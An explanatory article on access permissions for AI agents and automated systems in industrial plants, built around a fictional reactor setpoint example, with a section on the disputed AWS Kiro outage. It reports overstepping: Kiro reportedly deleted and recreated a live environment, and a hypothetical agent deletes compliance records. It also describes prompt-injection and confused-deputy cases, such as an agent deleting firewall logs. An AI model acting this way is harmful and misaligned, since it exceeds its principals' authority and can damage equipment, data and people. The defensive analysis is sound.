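# Access permissions for automated systems controlling industrial equipment

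## Industrial control systems and who may change what

Factories, refineries and waterworks use computers, collectively called operational technology (OT), to measure and change physical processes. Access permissions determine which people and programs may alter what these computers do. For decades, plants have used automated systems, meaning any software that recommends or carries out changes to equipment or access. Some newer ones are AI agents, which use an AI model to choose their own steps and act through software tools. Both older and newer systems can have access that the people working with them lack, or recommend actions that those people aren't permitted to take.

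In a fictional chemical plant, a reactor is running at 174 °C when an AI system that looks for better yields recommends a setpoint of 183 °C (a setpoint is the target value that a controller tries to hold). The plant's rules let the operator on duty choose a setpoint from 150 to 180 °C, and the shift supervisor may go up to 185 °C. The operator is therefore not allowed to enter 183 °C, even if the recommendation is chemically sound. What happens next depends on whether the control software would accept that value from the operator's screen and whether the AI system could write it directly.

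### From sensors to business networks

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loop as the basic unit of a plant. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature in a reactor, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the target value, or setpoint, calculates a correction and sends it to an actuator, such as a valve or motor. If the reactor is too hot, the valve opens slightly to let in more coolant, and the sensor measures the resulting drop in temperature. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a type of industrial computer. Its program, called the control logic, determines how the equipment responds to the controller's inputs.

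Loops can also nest, with one loop supplying another's setpoint. The reactor's temperature controller might continually adjust the setpoint of a second controller, which regulates the cooling jacket. This complicates access because a program that took over the jacket's setpoint could change the reactor's temperature without changing the reactor's setpoint, which is the value the operator's 180 °C limit covers.

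People interact with the control loops through operator screens, or human-machine interfaces (HMIs). Operators and engineers use these to watch the process, enter setpoints, and adjust control algorithms and controller parameters, so the same screen can allow changes with very different consequences. Supervisory systems form the level above these screens. On a single site such as a refinery, a distributed control system (DCS) sends setpoints to many local controllers and collects their data. Pipelines and power grids, which spread over long distances, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems. In one layout that NIST describes, a control centre polls its remote sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send them new setpoints.

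Hazardous processes usually have a safety instrumented system as well. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Designers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that a fault in those controls doesn't disable it, although some modern designs let the two exchange information.

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at the bottom to business networks at the top. In December 2025, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, joined seven partner agencies in publishing guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that gives examples of AI use at each level.

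| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models or reveal deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment faults and alert operators |
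| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | AI agents and language models that improve workflows; analysis of plant and IT data for threats |

Most of these uses involve watching, predicting or advising. The clear exception is level 1, where a small model may take part in local control. CISA and ASD's ACSC place large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and regard LLMs as almost certainly unfit to make safety decisions.

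The table shows typical practice, but research has already gone beyond it. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an LLM agent that is allowed to change setpoints on a working air-handling plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. The plant is a test installation, but its dehumidifier and chiller are commercial machines controlled by a PLC.

Levels matter for access because plants can build barriers between them. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a computer on the business network cannot reach a controller directly. A one-way gateway is stricter and lets data travel in only one direction. An AI system that only receives readings exported through such a gateway cannot write a setpoint, whatever its account permissions, but it can still recommend one for a person to enter.

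### Authority, permission, grant and approval

When people say the operator "can't" enter 183 °C, they may mean at least two different things. The rules may forbid the entry, or the software may reject it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), distinguishes four terms that help here. The survey deals with general software, such as an assistant that prepares a report and sends it to a client, so the terms need some adapting for a plant.

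Authority is what a person's role allows them to do under the plant's rules. A permission is an operation that the software or equipment lets an account perform. A grant is the act of giving an account a permission, with any conditions and time limit. An approval is a named person's confirmation that a particular grant or action may go ahead.

The reactor operator has authority to set temperatures up to 180 °C. If the control software accepts 183 °C from the operator's account, the account has a permission that the operator has no authority to use. An engineer who lets the AI system's account write setpoints between 170 and 180 °C for one night shift has made a grant. A supervisor who confirms 183 °C for the current batch has given an approval, and the operator's limit remains 180 °C for the next batch.

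Zhou and Zhang make two further points that apply here. The availability of a tool shows only what an agent can invoke, which may be more than it is authorised to do. Each boundary also needs its own decision, so permission to open a document does not include permission to send it to someone else. Similarly, an account that may read the reactor's temperature does not automatically have permission to set it. A program whose permissions exceed its user's authority can become a confused deputy, carrying out a request that the user had no authority to make.

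### Roles, least privilege and separation of duties

Plants rarely set permissions person by person. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as operator or control engineer, and then assigns people to roles. According to NIST's guide, this is useful because employees change jobs more often than the duties within a job change. An operator promoted to supervisor gets the supervisor's limit through the new role, so nobody has to edit a long list of individual rights.

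Least privilege is the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs. A simple version gives lower-ranking accounts read access and reserves write access for higher ones. Some equipment allows finer control. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, covers how plants can check each request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. It suggests setting read and write permissions for individual data points within a PLC. An optimiser could then read a reactor's temperature and pressure but write only the feed rate.

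Separation of duties splits a critical task between people so that no one person controls all of it. For example, an engineer who writes new control logic might need a colleague to authorise its installation. NIST asks organisations to consider whether one individual should hold several critical roles, and suggests extra auditing and personnel checks where a plant cannot divide the work. Automated systems make this separation harder to maintain. If one AI agent drafts, checks and installs a change through the same account, the duties are no longer separate, even though each step appears separately in the log.

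Permissions that differ by user require equipment that can identify individual users, and much of it cannot. OT commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years and sometimes far longer. Some systems support only group passwords, and many leave operators logged on continuously because the process never stops. CISA acknowledges that operators may share privileged accounts. If the reactor's operator and supervisor use the same login, the software cannot limit the operator to 180 °C and the supervisor to 185 °C, so the separate limits exist only in the plant's written rules.

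Plants often compensate with physical barriers, such as a locked cabinet or a control room that opens only to certain badges. These barriers are coarse, since everyone inside the room may have access to every function on the screen. They also do little to restrict service accounts (accounts used by software) when the software connects over the network.

### Five kinds of access

"Access to the reactor" could mean at least five things, and an automated system might hold any combination of them.

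The first permission is to read data. CISA and ASD's ACSC give the example of a maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data and predicts when equipment will need attention. Reading data doesn't move equipment, but it still carries risks because readings and plant diagrams can help an attacker plan.

The second kind of access lets a system recommend actions but not write anything, so any physical effect depends on a person acting on the advice. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) proposes that LLM agents first act as non-critical advisers, helping with tasks such as setpoint changes, before they get direct control. The evidence for this proposal is modest, because the paper's tests of continuous control tracked a single setpoint and its fault scenarios were abstract models, not records from a real plant.

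The third kind of permission, writing setpoints, lets a system change the values a controller aims for. The agent in *Narrow and Deep* can do this through only one route, where software checks whether the agent may change that setpoint and whether the new value is within a permitted range.

The fourth kind is changing control logic. Unlike a new setpoint, which works within the controller's existing program, new logic can replace that program and any limits it places on setpoints. The PLC-programming assistant in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) can draft code, but an engineer must explicitly confirm before the code is deployed to the controller. The demonstration used a small machine that sorts coloured metal discs, so it offers little evidence about hazardous processes. Many PLCs also have a physical key switch, and NIST recommends leaving it in the "Run" position except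 during programming.

Some settings fall between setpoints and logic. Tuning values determine how strongly a controller reacts to an error, and protection thresholds determine when equipment shuts down. Both are numbers, like setpoints, but changing them alters how the plant responds, so it makes sense to treat them as control logic. *OperAItor* (2026) takes roughly this approach. Its LLM agent responds to faults in a simulated chemical process by issuing supervisory commands, but it has no access to tuning values or protection thresholds and cannot bypass the safety instrumented system.

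The fifth permission is granting access to others. It does not change equipment itself, but it can be used to give out any of the other four. An automated system with this permission could raise the operator's limit to 250 °C or widen its own, so human approval matters before new access takes effect.

The list runs roughly from less reach to more, but this order is a poor guide to the danger of any single action. A setpoint of 240 °C could do more harm in an hour than a careful logic change does in a year, and a bad recommendation has the same effect as a bad command if the operator always follows recommendations.

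### Why a wrong permission matters more in a plant

In an office system, a wrong permission might expose a file or let someone overwrite it. That can be serious, but an administrator can often withdraw the permission and restore the file from a backup. In a plant, a command may move a valve before anyone withdraws the permission, and restoring the old setpoint does not recover a ruined batch. CISA lists damaged equipment, environmental harm and injuries to workers or the public among the possible results of a cyber incident, and an honest mistake with the same permission can have the same results.

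Stopping a system is also a less dependable remedy in a plant than in an office. Office staff can usually reboot a malfunctioning computer, but NIST warns that this is usually unacceptable in OT, where owners may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Cutting the plant's systems off from each other can disrupt critical processes and itself cause a safety incident. Suppose the fictional reaction gives off heat, and someone disables an AI system's account while it is partway through changing both the feed and the cooling. The reaction will continue, and the feed may already be at its new, higher rate while the cooling is still at the old one.

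The right response therefore depends on where the intrusion is. If an intruder has reached the safety network, CISA suggests that shutting down the plant can limit the damage to financial loss. If the intrusion affects only a disconnected engineering workstation, the owner may reasonably keep the plant running.

Too little access can also be dangerous. An operator who has to type a password while the temperature climbs may respond too late, a problem that NIST calls a particular challenge of OT. CISA treats emergency access as non-negotiable and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which work for a short time and leave a detailed record.

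### The reactor's four limits

The fictional reactor now runs at 174 °C, and four limits bear on any change to its setpoint.

| Source of the limit | Value | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's role | 150 to 180 °C | Authority |
| Shift supervisor's role | Up to 185 °C | Authority |
| Safety instrumented system | Trips at 195 °C | A physical safeguard |
| Controller | Accepts 0 to 250 °C | The range the equipment allows |

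The controller accepts values across a 250-degree range, but the operator has authority over only 30 degrees of it. The controller's range does not reflect the plant's rules. The manufacturer or installer may have chosen that range to cover cleaning, start-up and other products.

The controller would accept a setpoint of 200 °C and raise the temperature until the safety system tripped at 195 °C. The trip would probably prevent the worst outcome, but it would cause an emergency shutdown. A setpoint of 130 °C is below the operator's range but would not trip the safety system, which limits only high temperatures. Low temperatures can also be dangerous, because in some processes cooling lets unreacted material build up and then react all at once.

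A setpoint of around 190 °C is the most problematic. Neither the operator nor the supervisor is authorized to enter it, but the controller would accept it, and the safety system would not react unless the temperature overshot by another five degrees. An AI system with permission to write this setpoint could enter 190 °C on its own unless someone has set a tighter limit on its account.

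## Automated systems with more access than their operators

The reactor's AI system could enter 190 °C because, when the plant installed it, an engineer gave it a service account that can write the controller's full range of 0 to 250 °C. The operator may enter only 150 to 180 °C. Excess access is anything the system can do that the person making the request may not, which here means entering temperatures below 150 °C or above 180 °C.

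For the operator, the excess covers 220 of the 250 degrees, with 150 below the permitted range and 70 above it. The excess depends on who makes the request. It is 215 degrees for a shift supervisor who has the same lower limit and may go up to 185 °C, and the full 250 for a maintenance planner with no authority over the setpoint. Calculating the excess therefore requires the requester's limits as well as the account's settings. When an optimiser runs on a timer, with no requester, the sensible comparison is with the authority of whoever is responsible for it on that shift.

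An automated system can have no more access than its operator and still break the rule of least privilege. If the optimiser only ever needs to write temperatures from 170 to 180 °C, permission to write 150 to 180 °C is more than its task requires, even though the operator can also write any value in that range.

It is sometimes reasonable for an automated system to have more access than its operator. For example, a reactor's temperature controller moves the coolant valve all day, while the operator may have no authority to move it by hand. This is usually fine because the controller runs a fixed program and the operator can only set the target temperature. But an AI agent accepts requests in ordinary language, so anyone who can type to it can ask for any operation its account allows.

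### How the excess builds up

Excess access often starts with a broad service account. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* says that organisations tend to grant permissions too widely at the design stage. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre published the guidance in May 2026 with agencies from the other "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). It is mainly about IT systems, and its examples come from offices. They include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

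When automated systems have more access than their operators, the reason is often convenience. The engineer who set up the reactor's optimiser knew that cleaning and start-up use temperatures outside the production range, and gave it one wide permission because that was easier than arranging several narrow ones.

More permissions then accumulate. In March the plant tests a new recipe, so the optimiser's account gets permission to change the feed rate. In July a contractor also lets it change the cooling jacket's setpoint for a weekend of testing. Each permission was granted for a good reason, but nobody is responsible for removing them, and removing the wrong one might stop production. Roles can speed this up, because a senior role often includes all the permissions of the roles below it. An engineer who puts the account in the supervisor role to solve one problem may give it dozens of other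 permissions. ASD's ACSC lists this kind of unintended inheritance among the ways agents end up with more rights than their function requires.

Some systems check permissions only when they start and rely on the result until they restart, so a change of operator can leave them with more access than the new operator has. Suppose the reactor's supervisor logs in at six in the evening and starts an AI agent, which the software limits to the supervisor's 185 °C. At ten the supervisor goes home and the operator takes over the same screen. If the software doesn't check again, the agent can still write 185 °C, five degrees above the operator's limit of 180 °C, even though no one has changed a permission. ASD's ACSC warns that an attacker can exploit such an out-of-date decision, and describes an invented customer-support agent that keeps using stored authorisations after an attacker has taken over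 one of its components.

An agent may not need its own account. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Manufacturing Business Technology, points out that an agent on an engineer's laptop works inside the engineer's logged-in session. If that session includes a remote connection to the plant, the agent can use it, even if the plant has never decided to adopt AI. In one of the article's hypothetical examples, an engineer asks an agent to make a laptop run faster, and the agent deletes large files that look unused, including archived production records on a shared drive.

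The engineer's account had permission to delete those records, but the engineer probably did not have the authority to do so, since the plant needed them for compliance reviews and investigations. If so, the account already had too much access, which allowed the agent's mistake to cause data loss.

Careful limits can still fail on old equipment that can't identify individual users. CISA reports that most OT networks also operate without authentication, so a device doesn't verify who sent a command. Some newer industrial protocols offer secure versions, but plants often disable them to simplify integration or to keep older equipment working. Suppose the engineer now uses the supervisory software to limit the optimiser's account to between 150 and 180 °C. If the controller accepts commands from any computer that can reach it, a program on the same network could bypass that software and send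 190 °C directly. The system's access then depends on its network connections as well as its account.

### The confused deputy

Excess access can sit unused for years. It becomes dangerous when someone's request causes the program to use it, making the program a confused deputy. The Five Eyes guidance illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario about a software-patching agent.

An organisation sets up an agent to install patches on company devices and gives it write access across the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch to every device and to clean up the firewall logs while doing so, and the agent does both.

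The insider has no authority to delete firewall logs, but only needs to be able to send the agent a request. The agent acts through its own account, and the file system allows the deletion because that account has permission to delete files. No software checks whether the person who made the request is authorized to delete the logs. The missing logs may make it harder to find out what else the insider did.

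The guidance uses the term "confused deputy" for a different hypothetical case, in which an agent handles procurement. The organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and, through carefully worded requests, gets the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because they record a trusted agent's actions, which delays detection. CISA describes logging in OT as often minimal, so plants may have even less evidence of an attack.

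A technician with no authority over reactor temperatures might ask the AI system for a status report and also tell it to set the reactor to 190 °C so that the batch finishes before the end of the shift. The service account has permission to write that value, so the controller accepts it, and the log shows only the service account. The technician might believe that 190 °C is allowed.

A well-trained AI model might refuse to delete firewall logs. It would have less reason to refuse a request for 190 °C, which looks like an ordinary value, and it may have no reliable way to tell who is typing. The request may also come from someone other than a user. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email or, in a plant, a work order or a supplier's manual. Anyone who writes text that reaches the agent could therefore make requests of it. One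 remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the requester are permitted to take it, but this requires the software to identify the requester.

### Comparing the rules with the installed settings

A plant's written policy and its installed settings can come to differ because different people maintain them. For example, a manager may change a role on paper while an old password still works on a controller. Finding these gaps by hand is slow, particularly when a person can reach a machine by more than one route.

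*Automated Fixing of Access Policy Implementation in Industrial Networked Systems* (Cheminod, Durante and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to automate the comparison between an access policy and the access users actually have. One model represents the policy, which uses roles to define the actions each user must be able to perform (S⁺) and those each user must be unable to perform (S⁻). The policy sets no requirement for actions on neither list. A second model describes the installation, including its rooms, doors, network links, devices, passwords and keys. From this second model, software calculates everything each user can actually do (I).

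Each entry in these sets combines a user, an operation and an object, such as "Tom, administer, PLC". The software then looks for two kinds of error:

- S⁺ \ I contains actions that the policy allows but the installation doesn't make possible, so the user has too little access.
- S⁻ ∩ I contains actions that the policy forbids but the installation makes possible, so the user has too much.

The installation matches the policy only if both sets are empty.

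The paper's worked example is a small invented plant with two users, an operator called Tom and a supervisor called Amy. One room contains a supervisory computer. The next room contains a field device and an industrial computer that serves as the PLC. The industrial computer runs a control program and communicates with the field device over the network.

| Action | Tom: policy | Tom: installation | Amy: policy | Amy: installation |
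|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the control program and field device | Allowed | Possible | Allowed | Possible |
| Administer the field device | Forbidden | Not possible | Allowed | Possible |
| Administer the control program | Forbidden | Not possible | Allowed | Not possible |
| Administer the industrial computer | Forbidden | Possible | Allowed | Not possible |

Tom has too much access and Amy has too little, both because of one password. The industrial computer has a single user account, and anyone who logs in to it can administer the computer. Tom has the password for that account, but Amy doesn't, so she can't administer the computer. She has the administrator password for the control program but can't use it without first logging in to the computer.

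To find a repair, the method identifies which combinations of keys and passwords make each action possible. For example, administering the industrial computer requires the key to the plant entrance, the computer's password, and either a login on the supervisory computer or the key to the second room. A standard solver takes these conditions, encoded as a logical formula, and searches for a set of credentials that gives each user every required action and no forbidden one.

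The solver's answer is to take the industrial computer's password from Tom and give it to Amy. Tom can still do his job from the supervisory computer. The solver also finds that Tom doesn't need the key to the second room, although keeping it would not break the policy.

The method, presented as a first step, changes only who holds which credentials, not the devices or the network. There may be no way to distribute credentials that satisfies the policy. In the example, the same credentials let a user both log in to the industrial computer and administer it. If Tom's job required him to log in without being able to administer anything, no distribution of keys and passwords would work, and the plant would have to change the computer itself. This problem arises with equipment that can't distinguish one user from another.

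The model could represent an AI system's service account as another user, with passwords but no door keys. For the reactor, however, it would treat writing 175 °C and writing 190 °C as the same operation, "write the setpoint". A modeller would have to define writes inside and outside the operator's range as separate operations before the comparison could show that the optimiser has more access than the operator.

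The bigger practical difficulty is describing the installation. If the plant's staff have forgotten about a network link, the model will omit it too, and the comparison may find no problems when some exist. Cheminod and colleagues tested the idea on their small example, so we can't tell from the paper how much work it would take to apply it to a refinery.

### Documented cases in plants

There is no publicly known case of an AI system in a plant using access its operator lacked. The nearest published incident involved an ordinary software update. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reported that Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia went into an emergency shutdown on March 7, 2008, and stayed down for 48 hours.

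An engineer at a nuclear plant installed a software update on a computer on the plant's business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and the update synchronised data between the two. When the computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the nuclear fuel and shut the reactor down. The plant's technicians knew that some business and control computers could communicate in both directions, but the engineer didn't know that the update would synchronise the two systems or that rebooting the business computer would reset data on the control system.

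The business computer needed only to read data for monitoring, but it could also erase data that the safety systems relied on. It therefore had more access than its task required, regardless of the engineer's own authority. A spokeswoman for the plant's operator said that the emergency systems had worked as designed and that the malfunction never endangered the plant. After the malfunction, engineers physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

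Language models also typically run on business networks, separate from the controllers. The two-way connection between the business and control networks was the important factor at Hatch, and an AI agent on a machine with that connection could have used it too.

The lack of public AI cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. Joe Weiss, a control-system security consultant, told Krebs that the Hatch incident became public because the US nuclear regulator documents all unusual events, while other kinds of plant don't publish theirs. He expected similar events had happened elsewhere.

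### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December. According to the newspaper, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Amazon disputes the newspaper's account of the cause, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* presents both sides.

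According to the *Financial Times*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, although they normally would have.

Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. The company received no customer inquiries about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action.

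Both accounts describe an agent working with an engineer's permissions. Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved but called this a coincidence, arguing that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with the same role. That is right about the permissions, but a role doesn't delete anything by itself, and an engineer working by hand might have chosen a less drastic repair. On the published evidence, the outage required both the broad role and the decision to delete, so it shouldn't be attributed to AI or access controls alone.

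It is less clear what the engineer knew, and Amazon's public statement doesn't settle the question. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention". If Kiro asks for authorisation by default, someone had presumably turned that setting off or approved the changes without looking closely.

The case also complicates the definition of excess access, because Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer's login but more than Amazon expected the engineer to have. Limiting the agent to its user's permissions would therefore not have prevented the outage, since those permissions were already too broad.

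Afterwards AWS introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The Decoder found the timing of the safeguards hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error. But a second reviewer is a reasonable response to an overly broad role, whichever tool is using it, so the rule does little to settle the argument about cause.

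The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, involving another tool called Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false.

A separate dispute in March 2026 concerned Amazon's retail business. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one of the retail incidents had involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had then followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

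### Too little access and shared accounts

In the 2017 example, Amy has the opposite mismatch, with authority to administer the industrial computer but no password for it. Tom has the password, so the quickest solution is for her to borrow it. Since the computer has only one user account, its login records wouldn't show which of them had logged in.

There is less evidence on how often staff share accounts because their own access is too narrow. CISA attributes shared operator accounts to the nature of some operational technology environments and doesn't say how many staff share them for this reason. It does warn that temporary access must arrive promptly, or staff may turn to "shadow IT", meaning tools and workarounds that their organisation hasn't approved. The same pressure could plausibly lead them to share accounts.

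Suppose the reactor operator regularly needs 183 °C late at night, and the supervisor who may approve it takes half an hour to arrive. After a few spoiled batches, the supervisor leaves their own login with the operator. The operator is still authorized only up to 180 °C, but can now enter 185 °C on any night for any reason, and the log will record the change under the supervisor's name. If the operator later opens an AI assistant in a session under that login, the assistant will also have the supervisor's permissions.

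A plant that cuts access too far can cause the same problem. If an engineer limits the optimiser's account to 150 to 180 °C and forgets that cleaning requires 120 °C, the night shift may run the optimiser under the engineer's login, which has far broader permissions than the old service account. CISA suggests using password vaults, which store and regularly change privileged passwords, to manage shared accounts and eventually phase them out. Phasing them out completely requires equipment that supports more than one account, and the industrial computer in Tom and Amy's plant has only one.

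## Recommendations beyond an operator's authority

Suppose the reactor's AI system can now only recommend setpoints, and it recommends 184 °C, which is above the operator's limit of 180 °C but within the supervisor's limit of 185 °C. It might also recommend giving the operator the supervisor role, or ask for permission to write 184 °C itself. A recommended setpoint affects one batch, while a new role for the operator or broader permissions for the system would change who can write setpoints from then on.

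### Advice to take an action

An optimiser typically has sensor readings, records of past batches and a model that predicts yield. It may have no data on who is on shift or which settings that person is authorised to enter. A recommendation of 184 °C may therefore look the same on the operator's screen as one of 178 °C, even if only the lower setting is within the operator's authority.

If the operator's account can write the full range, the operator can type in 184 °C, perhaps assuming that the system would never suggest a forbidden value. An "apply" button that uses the optimiser's service account would make the optimiser a confused deputy. Both outcomes are more likely because people tend to rely too heavily on automated advice.

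The plant could have the software hide any recommendation outside the operator's range. This has some value because it keeps the screen clear. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that erroneous AI alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. But the supervisor, who could have approved 184 °C, would never see the recommendation. The plant also wouldn't know how often the optimiser proposes values above 180 °C. Frequent proposals might mean that the limit is out of date or that the model has become less accurate.

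Another design shows the recommendation with a label such as "above your limit; the shift supervisor may approve". The operator can then call the supervisor or compare the advice with the instrument readings. The software has to identify who is at the screen, which it can't do if operators share a login. The label doesn't stop anyone from entering the recommended value, so the operator's account still needs its own limit.

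The software could instead send the recommendation straight to the supervisor, who has the authority to act on it but may be in another building and not have watched this batch. The operator might know that a temperature sensor has been reading low since the afternoon. If the operator never sees the recommendation, the supervisor may approve it without that information.

Combining the last two designs is probably best for the reactor. The operator and the supervisor both receive the labelled recommendation and the reason for it, but only the supervisor's account can apply it.

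### Could filtering hide a safety warning?

A plant can tolerate losing some yield but may not be able to tolerate missing a hazard. Suppose the optimiser recommends 184 °C because its model estimates that unreacted material is building up at 174 °C. A filter that checks only the recommended temperature will hide this warning along with the setpoint. The operator may have authority to cut the feed, which would stop more material from accumulating, but has no reason to do so without the warning. Heating the reactor could even be the wrong response if a lot of material has already built up, because the material might then react all at once.

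When a recommendation is beyond the operator's authority, sending it to the supervisor doesn't always solve the problem. If the coolant flow is falling, the system might recommend 145 °C when neither the operator nor the supervisor is allowed to enter a value below 150 °C. Nobody on shift has authority to enter the recommended value, so a routing rule could leave the message in a process engineer's inbox until morning.

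These cases are a good reason not to hide advice by default, but they don't justify letting the operator enter 184 °C. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source that may authorise one. In their office example, a trusted directory can identify an approved recipient, but a document asking an agent to copy in someone else doesn't authorise that disclosure. Likewise, everyone on shift can see that material may be building up, but the supervisor still decides the setpoint.

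A plant could hide advice about yield but always show advice about safety. That depends on software sorting the two correctly, and in the coolant example a mistake could hide a safety warning. The plant's ordinary alarms and safety instrumented system therefore need to work whether or not the AI system flags a problem.

### Using the plant's change management

CISA and ASD's ACSC say that operators and engineers can put recommendations from more passive AI systems through an existing change management process, the plant's procedure for proposing, reviewing and recording changes. The AI system's advice then has the same standing as a colleague's suggestion, and someone with the relevant authority decides whether to follow it.

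The guidance leaves the details to each plant, but a three-day review is too slow for tonight's batch. The plant could reserve the full review for values outside everyone's existing limits. The supervisor could then approve 184 °C directly, while 190 °C would need an engineering review. If the optimiser recommends 184 °C every night, the plant should review the operator's limit instead of relying on a nightly exception.

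The agencies also want logs to identify the AI system separately from users and other machines. An investigator could then see that the AI system proposed 184 °C and a particular supervisor approved it.

### Recommending a role or permission for a person

After several weeks of nightly approvals, an access-management program might recommend giving the operator the supervisor role. The program typically has records of the permissions each account holds and uses, but it may have no record of why the operator's limit is 180 °C. Perhaps the operator hasn't finished the training for higher temperatures, or the plant's managers want two people involved above that limit.

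The recommendation often goes to a system administrator, who can change roles but may know little about the reactor. If the administrator accepts it, the control software will let the operator enter 184 °C. But the operator is still only authorized to go up to 180 °C, unless someone entitled to change the plant's rules has raised that limit.

Many of these programs base their recommendations on past use. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that compares the permissions an account holds with those it used in the previous 90 days and suggests removing or shrinking the role. The tool keeps some unused permissions that a machine-learning model predicts the account will need, based partly on which permissions other accounts use together. It suggests more access only for accounts that run Google's own services, and a person must apply each change. Amazon's cloud has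 a tool that writes a policy from a user's recent activity, although *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) cautions that the policy may be too strict.

Ninety days is a short period for judging whether a permission is unused at a plant. If a reactor needs cleaning at 120 °C twice a year, permission to set that temperature will look unused for months at a time, and emergency permissions may look unused for years.

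*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan to combine personnel records, work assignments and past use to decide who may access company data. When a request doesn't fit a person's work, the software can prompt for a reason or a manager's approval. The design is for offices, and the paper reports no measured results. A plant might use shift rotas and training records in the same way, but after a last-minute shift swap, an outdated rota could give the wrong person the supervisor's limit.

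### Why past use can preserve old excess

Policy mining is the automatic derivation of access rules from a log of past decisions. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation, Not Selection*, define it as finding the smallest set of rules, Π, that fits the log. If P is the set of requests that the old system permitted, D is the set it denied, and cov(Π, X) is the part of a set X that the new rules would allow, then the rules must satisfy:

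cov(Π, P) = P and cov(Π, D) = ∅

The new rules must allow everything in P and nothing in D, so the definition treats every past permission as correct. If the optimiser once wrote 190 °C and the controller accepted it, that request is in P, and a perfect mining algorithm will produce a rule that allows it. The denials don't help much here because the reactor's controller accepts anything from 0 to 250 °C, so its log contains no refusals that would reveal the operator's or supervisor's limits.

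Tools that remove unused permissions avoid part of this problem, but they can't distinguish necessary use from a bad habit. Google Cloud acknowledges this limitation for permissions that let one service account impersonate another. If an account is using such a permission, the tool can't safely suggest removing it, however risky the permission is.

Copying an existing account's permissions can be worse than basing permissions on past use. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, analysed 789 open-source cloud applications and found that 47.7% had permissions their code didn't need. The applications held 418.75 permissions on average and needed 1.55. Wildcards, which grant many operations in a single entry, greatly inflate the average number held. In one small task-management application, five functions shared six permissions although each needed only one, so the function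 that listed tasks could also delete them. The ratio in a plant may be very different, but a new service account copied from an old one will inherit any excess permissions.

Plants also have production recipes, which describe what the equipment needs to do next. In *A Recipe-based Algorithm for Access Control in Modular Automation Systems*, Leander, Čaušević and Hansson derive permissions from these recipes. In their example, a reactor mixes and heats three materials, then empties into a distiller, and later steps filter and package the product. Their algorithm gives the program running the recipe permission for each operation listed. Deactivating the recipe removes the permissions that came only from it.

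This method ignores past use, so it doesn't carry over old excess. Its permissions are still fairly broad because they last for the whole recipe. The program could heat the reactor after emptying it, which Leander and colleagues mention as a possible cause of fire. Permission to heat also sets no maximum temperature, so the method wouldn't distinguish 175 °C from 184 °C.

### How language models compare with a reference

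Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared language models' access decisions or policies with phone users' choices, cloud policies, an annotated set of written rules, or artificial data with known rules. None of the experiments used industrial data.

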